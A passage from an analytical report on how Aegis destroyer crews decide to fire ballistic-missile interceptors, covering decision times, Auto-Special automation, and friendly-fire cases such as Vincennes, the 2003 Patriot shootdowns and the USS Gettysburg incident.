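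The wording of the 2014 order also deals with satellite launches. A rocket is a target if it fails and starts falling toward Japan, but not if it will pass safely over the country. The minister sets this condition in advance, so the forces have to judge only whether a particular rocket meets it.

Japan originally expected to have time to issue an order before each launch. Ikeda (2023) recalls in *Japan's Strategy to Confront North Korea's Nuclear and Ballistic Missiles* that Japan's 2003 plans assumed either an announcement or clear signs of preparation. This approach still worked in April 2023, when the minister had destroyers and Patriot units prepare for an expected satellite launch and told them an order might follow. But it works badly against mobile launchers that can fire without warning. Since 2016 the government has reportedly kept an order in force for months at a time instead of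 waiting for signs of a particular launch.

NATO has to settle the same question among 32 governments. When the Aegis Ashore site in Romania was being planned, Williams expected it to begin under American command alone, with its relationship to NATO undecided. In July 2016 NATO declared that the site, American destroyers based in Spain and a radar in Turkey could work together under NATO command. Ministers cannot meet while a missile is in the air, so they have to exercise control mainly through rules agreed beforehand, which NATO does not publish. The Joint Chiefs recommend standing rules and advance agreements for any multinational missile defense, partly because some governments forbid their forces to perform certain tasks and local commanders may not be able to speak for their governments. American forces follow a coalition's rules if the defense secretary authorizes it, but they keep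 their own right of self-defense. If the coalition's rules appeared to conflict with that right, an American crew in Romania would follow American rules until their superiors resolved the question.

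## What the crew decides after a launch is detected

Before an enemy launches a missile, people outside the crew decide which places a destroyer should defend and who may order a shot. After the launch, the crew still has to confirm that the missile fits those instructions, prepare the ship to fire safely and order the shot. In the baseline case, where the missile has a range of 1,000 kilometers, the crew can usefully fire between 150 and 250 seconds after the enemy launch.

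### The engagement step by step

The table lists the steps in their usual order, but a crew works on several at once. The division of work for an SM-3 shot is partly inferred.

| Step | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Alert that a missile has launched | Machine detects it; people at a ground station announce it |
| Track appears on the ship's displays | Machine |
| Predicted impact point | Machine |
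| Confirming that the object is a threat | Either: an operator or a doctrine statement can label it hostile |
| Checking that an interceptor can reach it | Machine |
| Choosing the interceptor and the number | Either: the computer can apply a preset rule, or an officer can choose |
| Clearing the deck | Person |
| Enabling the launcher | Person, with the key of the fire inhibit switch |
| Order to fire | Person in Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM; machine in Auto-Special |
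| Guiding the interceptor | Machine |
| Watching the intercept and aborting if necessary | Person |
| Firing again | Either, depending on the setting |

The alert gives the crew time that the decision-time calculation leaves out. If it reaches the ship 60 seconds after launch, the crew has another 90 seconds before a firing-quality track exists. The tactical action officer can use that time to call the captain, order people off the deck and check how many SM-3s remain. Without an alert, the crew has to do all of this in the 100 seconds after the track appears.

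Once the computer has a track, it predicts where the missile will land. On an efficient path the range is v²/g, so a small speed error e shifts the predicted impact point by about 2ve/g. For the 1,000-kilometer missile, an error of 5 meters per second shifts it by about 3 kilometers, and an error of 20 meters per second shifts it by about 13. If the target is a coastal city such as Tel Aviv, a 13-kilometer error can put the predicted impact point in open water when the missile will actually hit an apartment block.

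An operator or a doctrine statement can confirm the threat by checking that the track matches the satellite report and follows a ballistic path. The computer calculates whether an interceptor can arrive in time, and an operator can add little to that calculation.

People can contribute more to the choice of how many interceptors to fire. A preset rule may call for two SM-3s, but an officer who has just heard over the radio that another ship has fired at the same missile can fire one or none.

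Missiles leave their cells in a blast of hot exhaust, so someone must check that no sailors are on deck nearby. The tactical action officer then turns the key to green. Whoever holds engagement authority orders the shot, unless a doctrine statement in Auto-Special is active for that kind of track.

After launch, the crew watches on a display as the interceptor and the target converge. In the baseline case, it has no time to wait for the result and fire again, but other defenders may still have a chance to intercept the target. When USS Thomas Hudner helped defend Israel in June 2025, it worked with American air defenses on the ground, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy destroyer returns home after Caribbean, Iran war deployments* (2026). In such an arrangement, a crew that promptly reports a miss gives a battery on land more time to respond.

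### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre saw how fast a trained team can work through these steps when he visited the Navy's Aegis training center. Captain Galluch played the ship's captain, and qualified sailors sat at the kind of consoles they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre describe what he saw but not record the exact commands.

For the manual shot, the team put one simulated track on the screen and Galluch ordered them to target it. Three sailors worked out the firing solution, reporting each step as they completed it. Galluch had the tactical action officer turn the key to green, then gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. The whole process took well under a minute by Scharre's watch. In Semi-Auto, the computer produced part of the firing solution, which cut the time by more than half. The team also fired a shot in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't give a time for it.

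For Auto-Special, the team activated the doctrine with the key still at red. When a track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and Scharre counted only a few heartbeats before a sailor announced that the missiles had launched. The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back to red. In the last run, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered the team to abort. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight.

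Galluch told Scharre that the goal is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". The demonstration met that goal even in Auto-Special. The team had seen the target before turning the key, so turning it amounted to ordering the shot. But if another target had appeared while the key was still green, the computer could have fired at it before anyone looked at it.

The demonstration was also much easier than combat. The team faced one target at a time and already knew that each was a threat. Nobody had to clear a deck or keep track of a helicopter. Scharre's times therefore show how quickly people can operate the controls, and they include almost no time for deciding what to do.

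Even so, the times suggest that a crew could fire a single SM-3 manually within the baseline's 100 seconds, if the steps are similar. Suppose a manual shot takes 50 seconds and a Semi-Auto shot takes 20. A crew handling targets one at a time could fire at two missiles manually in that time, or at five in Semi-Auto.

The ability to abort could be especially useful with an SM-3, because in the baseline case the interceptor flies for 150 seconds, longer than the crew has to decide before launch. The crew could fire early, keep checking the track and destroy the interceptor if the target turned out to be a satellite launcher passing overhead. That would still use up an interceptor. Scharre does not name the missile in the simulation, however, and how late a crew can abort an SM-3 is not public.

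### Nine to 20 seconds in the Red Sea

The best-known combat testimony comes from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in late 2023. They were the first force to fire ballistic missiles at ships. In May 2024, Commander Jeremy Robertson, the captain of the destroyer USS Carney, described the crew's response to reporters (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship could engage it, then make sure nobody was on deck. He said the whole process took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

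Aegis can calculate whether a missile is inbound and within reach, so the crew mainly has to read the display and decide whether to believe it. But someone has to check whether a sailor is standing near the launcher.

Commander Justin Smith, the captain of USS Mason, similarly told *60 Minutes* that he could see the missiles when they were one to two minutes away, which gave him nine to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev's transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*). In those seconds a crew may also have to choose a weapon, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

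A rough calculation shows that Smith's two figures are compatible. Suppose the crew first sees a missile 60 seconds before impact. The interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, and the crew wants to hit it at least 10 seconds before it arrives. That leaves 25 seconds. Forming a reliable track might take 10 of them, so the captain has 15 seconds to decide. With two minutes of warning, the same assumptions leave 75 seconds. The nine to 15 seconds may therefore describe the harder attacks, or the time crews allow themselves.

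Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, also gave nine to 15 seconds. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact. That seems too short for most of these attacks. A missile on an efficient path takes about 140 seconds to fly even 100 kilometers, and some Houthi missiles can reach targets about 480 kilometers away. Cooper may have been using round numbers or counting from the moment a ship detects the missile. None of the three officers explained how he measured these times, so their figures are best treated as estimates from experience.

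Robertson did not say which Aegis setting his crew used and declined to discuss specific weapons. If a manual shot took most of a minute at Dahlgren, a shot in nine seconds would probably require some automation, or a crew that had done much of the preparation before the missile appeared.

Robertson also said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers and watch teams, who may have to act before the captain can reach the combat information center.

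Crews could make some decisions before the missile was in the air. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told *60 Minutes* that a Houthi surveillance drone would often appear five or ten minutes before an attack. A crew that recognized this pattern could use that time to clear the deck and check its settings. Robertson said most of his crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, before they learned what to expect.

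Specialists on shore also helped. Robertson said his crew sent them Aegis data in real time and adjusted the system to suit conditions, which could differ even between morning and evening (Fabey, *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*). Cooper recalled at least three occasions when a ship used such advice to adjust its radar and tactics in the six to nine hours before it entered danger (Defense One, 2025). Crews had more than nine seconds to make these adjustments, which could affect whether they had a good track in time.

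Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times, and The War Zone's *USS Carney Destroyed 65 Houthi Targets During Its Cruise* notes that six of those engagements did not destroy the target, for unclear reasons. The record is good, but it includes drones and cruise missiles, which usually allow more time than ballistic missiles. It also does not show how often the crew correctly held fire.

### Defending another country

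Carney fought a very different engagement in April 2024, when it and USS Arleigh Burke were in the Mediterranean defending Israel. The two ships shot down four to six Iranian ballistic missiles, a senior military official told USNI News. Robertson's nine to 20 seconds do not apply to those shots, since the crew has 100 seconds to decide in the baseline. The missiles were also not aimed at the ships, so the crews could hold fire without endangering themselves.

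Holding fire can be the right choice when many missiles will fail anyway. *U.S. Navy Played Key Role in Protecting Israel From Iranian Missiles* (The Maritime Executive, 2024) cites a defense source who said that half of Iran's projectiles in that attack, counting both drones and missiles, failed in flight. A ballistic missile that fails during boost may never produce a track worth firing on, but one that breaks up later could lead a crew to waste an SM-3 on the pieces.

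Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on October 1, 2024, and two American destroyers launched a dozen interceptors, according to Defense One's *US destroyers intercept Iranian missiles as Mideast crisis intensifies* (2024). Even if each interceptor had targeted a different missile, the ships would have engaged only about one in 15. The rest were left to Israel's defenses or to fall where they would do no harm. Public accounts do not explain who chose the dozen shots or how.

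Navy Times (2025) reported that five Navy destroyers were defending Israel in June 2025. One was Thomas Hudner. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* gives the most detailed account of its engagements, citing an unnamed Navy official. The crew coordinated with Israeli counterparts to identify and engage incoming missiles. It fired at least 23 SM-3s and had at least nine confirmed kills, or about two and a half interceptors per confirmed kill. That ratio would fit a crew that usually fired in pairs and sometimes missed, but the report does not say so.

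Naval News also reports that the destroyers adapted their doctrine during the campaign to stop more missiles. That could mean new entries in the Aegis computer or new tactics. Either way, officers changed the instructions between attacks, based on what they had seen, and probably with more deliberation than they gave any single shot.

Drones were circling Thomas Hudner on its first night of missile defense. When one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated toward the ship, the crew made evasive maneuvers to find out whether it was attacking, then treated it as hostile. An Evolved SeaSparrow Missile hit it less than a mile from the ship. A second drone was following so closely that it was already too near for missiles, and the ship's 5-inch gun destroyed it with the third shot. Naval News writes that the ship's "combat management system decided" to use the gun, which might mean that the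 computer fired it automatically or only recommended it to an operator.

In March 2026, a Navy ship in the Mediterranean used an SM-3 to shoot down an Iranian missile headed for Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, according to an unnamed American military source quoted by Turkish Minute. Turkey's defense ministry credited NATO defenses and said debris had fallen in a Turkish province without hurting anyone. If the source is right, the crew or its commanders had to recognize from the predicted impact point that the missile was headed for Turkey and know whether they were authorized to shoot it down.

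USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. was the integrated air and missile defense commander for the Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group and provided ballistic missile defense during Operation Epic Fury, according to the Navy's account in Seapower Magazine (*USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment*, 2026). It also defended other Navy ships and forces in the region (Nieberg, *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home after 10 months at sea*, 2026). Its officers may therefore have decided which ship in the group should fire, as well as when to fire their own missiles.

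Captain Casey Mahon, the ship's commanding officer, praised the crew's attention to detail and its response to the pressures of the mission, but did not describe any firing decision. Commander David Cook of Thomas Hudner also spoke only in general terms about the 2025 fighting. So although captains have publicly estimated the decision time for a Houthi missile aimed at a nearby ship, there is no comparable public testimony about an SM-3 shot.

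### When many missiles arrive

An officer facing one missile decides whether to fire at it, but with twenty the officer has to decide which ones matter most, how many interceptors to keep in reserve, and whether the crew can still handle each target itself.

Suppose a ship has six SM-3 interceptors left and eight missiles are in the air. Three are headed for a city, three for an air base and two for empty desert. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, and their failures are independent. The officer ignores the two missiles headed for the desert and considers two ways to use the six interceptors.

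| Choice | Expected hits on the city | Expected hits on the base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One interceptor at each of the six missiles | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two at each missile headed for the city | 0.12 | 3 |

Concentrating on the city prevents about 0.5 hits there but allows 2.4 more on the base, so it is the better choice only if a hit on the city is more than five times as bad. But if batteries on land will stop nine in ten of the missiles that reach the base, concentrating on the city allows only 0.24 more hits on the base, and is better even if the two places are equally valuable. An officer who knows the state of those batteries could therefore choose better than a computer without that information. But the officer must have it before the attack or get it from someone within a few seconds.

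Both choices use all six interceptors. If a second salvo is likely, the officer may prefer to leave some incoming missiles to the batteries on land and keep two or three SM-3s. Robertson faced a similar problem in the Red Sea. His magazine was limited, so the crew used the 5-inch gun against some of the more predictable targets and saved missiles for others.

The number of targets also affects whether the crew turns on more automation. At 50 seconds per manual shot, a team firing at ten targets one after another would need more than eight minutes. Turning on an Auto-Special package would be much faster, but the officer would then approve a whole class of shots, including some at tracks that have not yet appeared.

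Friendly aircraft make that decision harder. In December 2023, USS Laboon and fighters from a carrier shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 12 drones over ten hours. A rule for automatically engaging ballistic missiles would be unlikely to endanger the fighters, but one for cruise missiles or drones might. The captain could automate only the response to ballistic missiles, though in a mixed attack other targets may take up most of the crew's attention.

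Attackers have good reason to mix their weapons. The Houthis combined ballistic missiles with cruise missiles and drones, according to The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*. CENTCOM (2026), the American command for the Middle East, reported that Iran launched missiles, drones and small boats at three destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026. In an attack like that, a tactical action officer has to watch for boats as well as missiles and drones.

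The officer also has to decide when to turn the automation off. Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in its first battle, according to the U.S. Navy. The fight lasted ten hours, an average of about one target every half hour, though they arrived at uneven intervals. A crew might need Auto-Special for two busy minutes of such a fight and then have time to examine targets for the next hour. If the crew leaves the doctrine active with the key at green during that hour, it gives up decisions it has time to make.

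### What a person can learn in ten seconds

Ten more seconds of thought can improve an operator's decision only if the operator could learn something in that time that would change it. Reaching headquarters usually takes longer than that. The display does not show whether the warhead is nuclear or whether the enemy launched by mistake, so considering those questions cannot improve the decision before the deadline, however important they are.

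In ten seconds, an officer can still notice a contradiction, such as a track that has no matching launch report, comes from only one sensor or first appeared in midair. The officer is unlikely to find the cause in that time, but could hold fire briefly, ask for another sensor's data or fire one interceptor instead of two.

The crew's other useful option is to wait. If the radar measures the missile's position at a steady rate and the errors are independent, the error in its estimated velocity shrinks with tracking time to the power of 1.5. Extending a track from 20 seconds to 30 therefore cuts the error by almost half. An uncertainty of 13 kilometers in the predicted impact point would fall to about 7, which may be enough to show that the missile will miss the city. Once the radar has tracked the missile for 100 seconds, another 10 seconds reduce the error by only about 13 percent. The computer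 refines the estimate automatically, but the officer must judge whether the improvement justifies losing 20 kilometers of interceptor reach during the delay.

The crew of USS Thomas Hudner learned about the drone by maneuvering and watching how it responded. That can work against a slow aircraft that someone is controlling. A coasting ballistic missile would follow the same path whatever the ship did, so the crew could learn nothing about the intent behind the launch by maneuvering.

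New information should also change the decision to fire only if it is strong enough to outweigh the consequences of being wrong. The Navy's standard missiles cost up to about $4 million each, while a destroyer costs more than $2 billion and carries about 300 people. Suppose a hit would destroy the ship and one interceptor would certainly prevent it. Counting only money, the captain should fire if there is more than about a one in 500 chance that the missile is real and will hit. Ten seconds of checking will rarely bring the estimated chance for a threatening ballistic track below that level.

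The crew may hold fire if the track shows that the missile will miss. In September 2026, Iran launched ballistic missiles toward an American carrier and a destroyer, which "successfully evaded" the attacks, according to CENTCOM (2026). The release doesn't make clear whether the ships maneuvered, fired interceptors or took no action as the missiles fell short.

The decision to fire is closer for an SM-3 crew defending a distant city, because each interceptor it fires is unavailable for the next missile. Learning that another ship has already fired, or that the missile is headed for the desert, can easily justify holding fire. If the track might be an aircraft with people aboard, a mistaken shot could kill them, which is far worse than losing $4 million. An altitude reading that takes two seconds could then be reason enough not to fire.

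## How operators and automation get engagements wrong

In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misinterpreted a correct altitude reading and thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner still climbing after takeoff. The ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

Crews have also trusted computers that were wrong. In 2003, Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after their computers reported missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets that its crew had mistaken for cruise missiles, partly because the people on watch did not know the ship's identification equipment was failing.

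### Four minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis. On the morning of July 3 it was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when the aircraft appeared on its radar. The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared, the captain, Will Rogers III, decided to fire, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

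Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had given the crew accurate data, including that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding mentions only the altitude, so Aegis may not have clearly labeled the aircraft as civilian.

Ding collects several explanations for the false reports. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. An operator who read 9,000 feet, turned their attention to the boats and then read 11,000 would have to remember the first number to know that the aircraft was climbing. Some operators may instead have mistaken the range, which was decreasing, for the altitude.

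Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who later reconstructed the engagement, found evidence that track numbers were mixed up. Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474. Another ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131, and Aegis apparently switched the airliner to that number without alerting anyone. The computer then gave 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 after that would have received accurate data on the American aircraft, which was descending.

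The official inquiries put more weight on "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously discount evidence against one. Later analysts blamed information overload and awkward displays. The explanations are compatible. A crew that expected an F-14 would be less likely to question a report that the aircraft was descending, and a plain "climbing" indicator would have made that report easier to question. Four minutes is more than twice the 100 seconds the baseline SM-3 crew has, but the extra time could help only if someone used it to recheck the altitude.

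### Patriot crews and automation bias

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in severe cases even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator may act on wrong information from the computer, or fail to act because the computer raised no alarm. One of their main examples is Patriot, a land-based system that automates engagements much as Aegis does.

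On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Such a missile could have been attacking the battery, so the rules let the crew fire in self-defense. They had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry that Ding cites. They trusted the classification, fired and killed both people aboard.

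The Army engineering psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders had added a precaution before the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, they wanted a second look at each target, so they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until a person brought a launcher to ready.

About ten days after the first shootdown, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

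The officer caused the launch without deciding to, and an Aegis crew could do the same by turning the fire inhibit key to green while a forgotten Auto-Special statement was active.

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, and its rules were too "brittle" for that, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous tracks badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but grew confident in it after using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

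By 2003, Hawley writes, crews had learned to carry out drills by rote and trust the system without question. They also had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened, a problem an Army general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who have only been monitoring a system tend to notice a fault late, and then they need more time to work out what is going on than a one-minute engagement gives them.

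Requiring a person to approve each shot does not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot at a misidentified target. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his explanation is not just hindsight. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

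The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot batteries' operations, had a cruder immediate reaction in 2003. It forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft, but there is often too little time to ask permission before engaging a ballistic missile. No more missiles arrived for Patriot to engage in that war, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

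### Gettysburg and the returning jets

The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown in December 2025. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the duty of subordinates to speak up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

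Aircraft from the carrier Harry S. Truman attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on December 21, 2024, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the American jets returned to land that night, Gettysburg fired two SM-2s about a minute apart, each at a different jet. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second jet's crew switched on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

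Gettysburg coordinated air defense for the whole strike group, yet it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser's officers took no part in planning the strike, and members of the combat information center team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense during the Houthi response, the captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors with concerns.

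The ship's equipment was also in poor condition. Its Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which sends radio queries to aircraft and displays their replies, had failed intermittently during the deployment. It sometimes showed old replies or did not match replies to the tracks that other units shared. Link 16, which should have carried the jets' position reports, was down for about three hours that evening.

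Several other checks weakened at about the same time. The watch in the combat information center was changing. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The E-2D, a radar plane meant to help monitor the sky, had radar trouble. Nobody had properly reported the IFF faults up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know the system was not working.

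The displays labeled the jets "unknown", not hostile. But Marine Corps Times reported that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the team concluded that the contacts were anti-ship cruise missiles. This was plausible because the strike group shot down two real ones around that time.

The crew did not know about the IFF fault, which mattered because a missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment works. Suppose an officer initially gives a contact a 20 percent chance of being a missile and an 80 percent chance of being a friendly jet, and then gets no reply.

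| Friendly jets whose replies normally reach the display | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| None | 20% |

An officer who thinks the IFF system is in the first condition when it is in the last will be far too sure that the contact is a missile. The Gettysburg crew probably started from a worse estimate than 20 percent, because they thought no friendly jets were left in the air. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. This is a less obvious form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning as evidence that a system is working.

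People outside the ship noticed the mistake but did not stop it. During the first engagement, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that had been labeled an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain, who had the authority to forbid the engagement, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report.

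Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That standard is demanding because the two shots came about a minute apart, but under command by negation the admiral's veto is the only outside check on the captain.

The investigators blamed Hodges most. They found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around his ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. Earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him, and people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

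The investigators held Hodges responsible for information that his team had failed to bring him, reasoning that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew beforehand. By that standard, his main failure came before the jets appeared, when he still had days to find out whether IFF worked. The time he had to judge the tracks is not public.

Another captain replaced Hodges a little over a month later. The Navy redacted the punishments from its report, so it is unclear whether his replacement was one of them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, signing off on the investigation, wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

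Navy officials later discovered that the IFF software fault was not confined to Gettysburg or to cruisers. They told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis and that the work was continuing. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives. Gettysburg had returned to service only that year after a nine-year modernization, according to The Maritime Executive, so neglected old equipment does not explain the trouble.

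### Service habits and software contracts

Kahn and colleagues blame the Patriot shootdowns largely on Army habits. The service's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training rewarded fast reactions. The Navy, they argue, preferred human judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors helped identify each track and could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode.

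A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to have more aircraft look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a crew could end up firing because of equipment it knew was unreliable.

The contrast fits the earlier cases well, since the Patriot crews accepted wrong labels and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data. Gettysburg, which shot down the jet a month after Kahn and colleagues published their report, fits less well. Investigators criticized its crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). That sounds more like the Army crews of 2003. Even if a service teaches general skepticism, its crews still need to know which equipment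 to doubt on a given night.

Ding looks for causes years earlier, in how the military buys software. In the traditional "waterfall" process, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and operators try it near the end. By then, changing a confusing display is slow and expensive, so operators have to use it as it is.

Ding's best evidence concerns the altitude display on Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He recalls shouting at his boss that the display needed to show how fast altitude was changing, and says the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. These are recollections after the fact, but the missing indicator bears directly on the crew's mistake. The official 153-page report on the shootdown never mentions RCA. Government auditors separately found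 that Aegis tests had been unrealistic, and critics noted that crews could guess where and when the test targets would appear.

Ding points out that Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft had already shown up in training exercises. A Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. His argument is weaker for the F/A-18. Patriot radars operating close together could produce "ghost" missile tracks by following the same aircraft, and he accepts that engineers would have struggled to foresee this.

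The Gettysburg shootdown partly supports his argument, because a software fault that affected ships across the fleet is the kind of problem he would expect. But more than 30 American warships fought in the region over about two years, with various Aegis software problems, and only Gettysburg is publicly known to have shot down an American jet. The faults probably made such a mistake more likely on many ships, while the lack of practice with the strike group and poor communication that night help explain why it happened on Gettysburg.

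### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

None of these shootdowns involved a real ballistic missile, and some of the errors would be hard to repeat in ballistic missile defense. A missile with a 1,000-kilometer range coasts at about 12 times an airliner's speed and peaks at about 20 times an airliner's altitude. An operator would have to misread the track very badly to confuse the two, and even then an SM-3 could not hit the airliner.

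The F/A-18 case applies better to Aegis because the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An SM-3 fired at a false track in space would most likely hit nothing. The SM-6 is more worrying because it works inside the atmosphere and has its own radar seeker. If a crew fired one at a false track close to the ship, it could conceivably home in on a nearby aircraft, as the Patriot interceptor did.

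Firing at a false track uses up interceptors even if it harms no one. If a ship has six SM-3s, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, the crew can expect to stop 4.8 missiles by firing one at each. If they have already fired two at a false track, they can expect to stop only 3.2. Regional warning crews accept more false alarms to give faster warnings, so an SM-3 crew may often have to judge doubtful reports. The SM-3 crew could also mistake a test launch for an attack, or aim at debris from a missile that has broken up. No public account describes an Aegis crew making these mistakes in combat.

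In a June 2017 SM-3 test, a sailor on the destroyer USS John Paul Jones accidentally labeled the target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself in flight. Military Times (2017) based that account on one unnamed source. The Missile Defense Agency's director did not comment on the sailor's mistake but ruled out the interceptor and Aegis as the root cause, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017).

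In that test, a person entered one wrong label and the system acted on it after launch, though nobody had confused a missile with an airplane. In the baseline case, the crew has no time for a second shot after a failure, so the same mistake would let the warhead through to the next layer of defense.

A Patriot battery also failed to stop a real ballistic missile in 1991, when an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding explains that the battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, making its tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. A crew that did not know about the error would have had little reason to intervene.

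An SM-3 crew may find it harder than the Gettysburg crew did to catch a computer's mistake. Pilots can answer a radio call or protest when shot at, and another aircraft can sometimes fly over to look. None of these checks is possible with a ballistic missile, and during engage on remote the crew cannot even compare the track with its own radar data.

Hawley criticizes Patriot but thinks a large ballistic missile attack calls for a high level of automation, because operators who try to control every engagement could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, with training built around difficult cases.

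The opposite danger is that a crew waits too long. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019), a Navy commander, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis to wait for permission. Supersonic cruise missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the call to battle stations. An SM-3 crew faces the same danger, because another 30-second check would use almost a third of the baseline crew's decision time.

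## Whether this arrangement amounts to meaningful human control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 diplomats were debating it at the United Nations. The phrase attracts wide agreement, but the people who use it often want different things. Liu and Xu explain in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that it has no universally accepted definition and is not part of the laws of war, and that the United States has criticized it as subjective.

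Most definitions of meaningful human control share core requirements. According to Liu and Xu, people must understand how a system reaches its decisions and be able to intervene effectively, and responsibility for the outcome must be traceable to them. They also cite a definition that requires enough time to make an informed choice.

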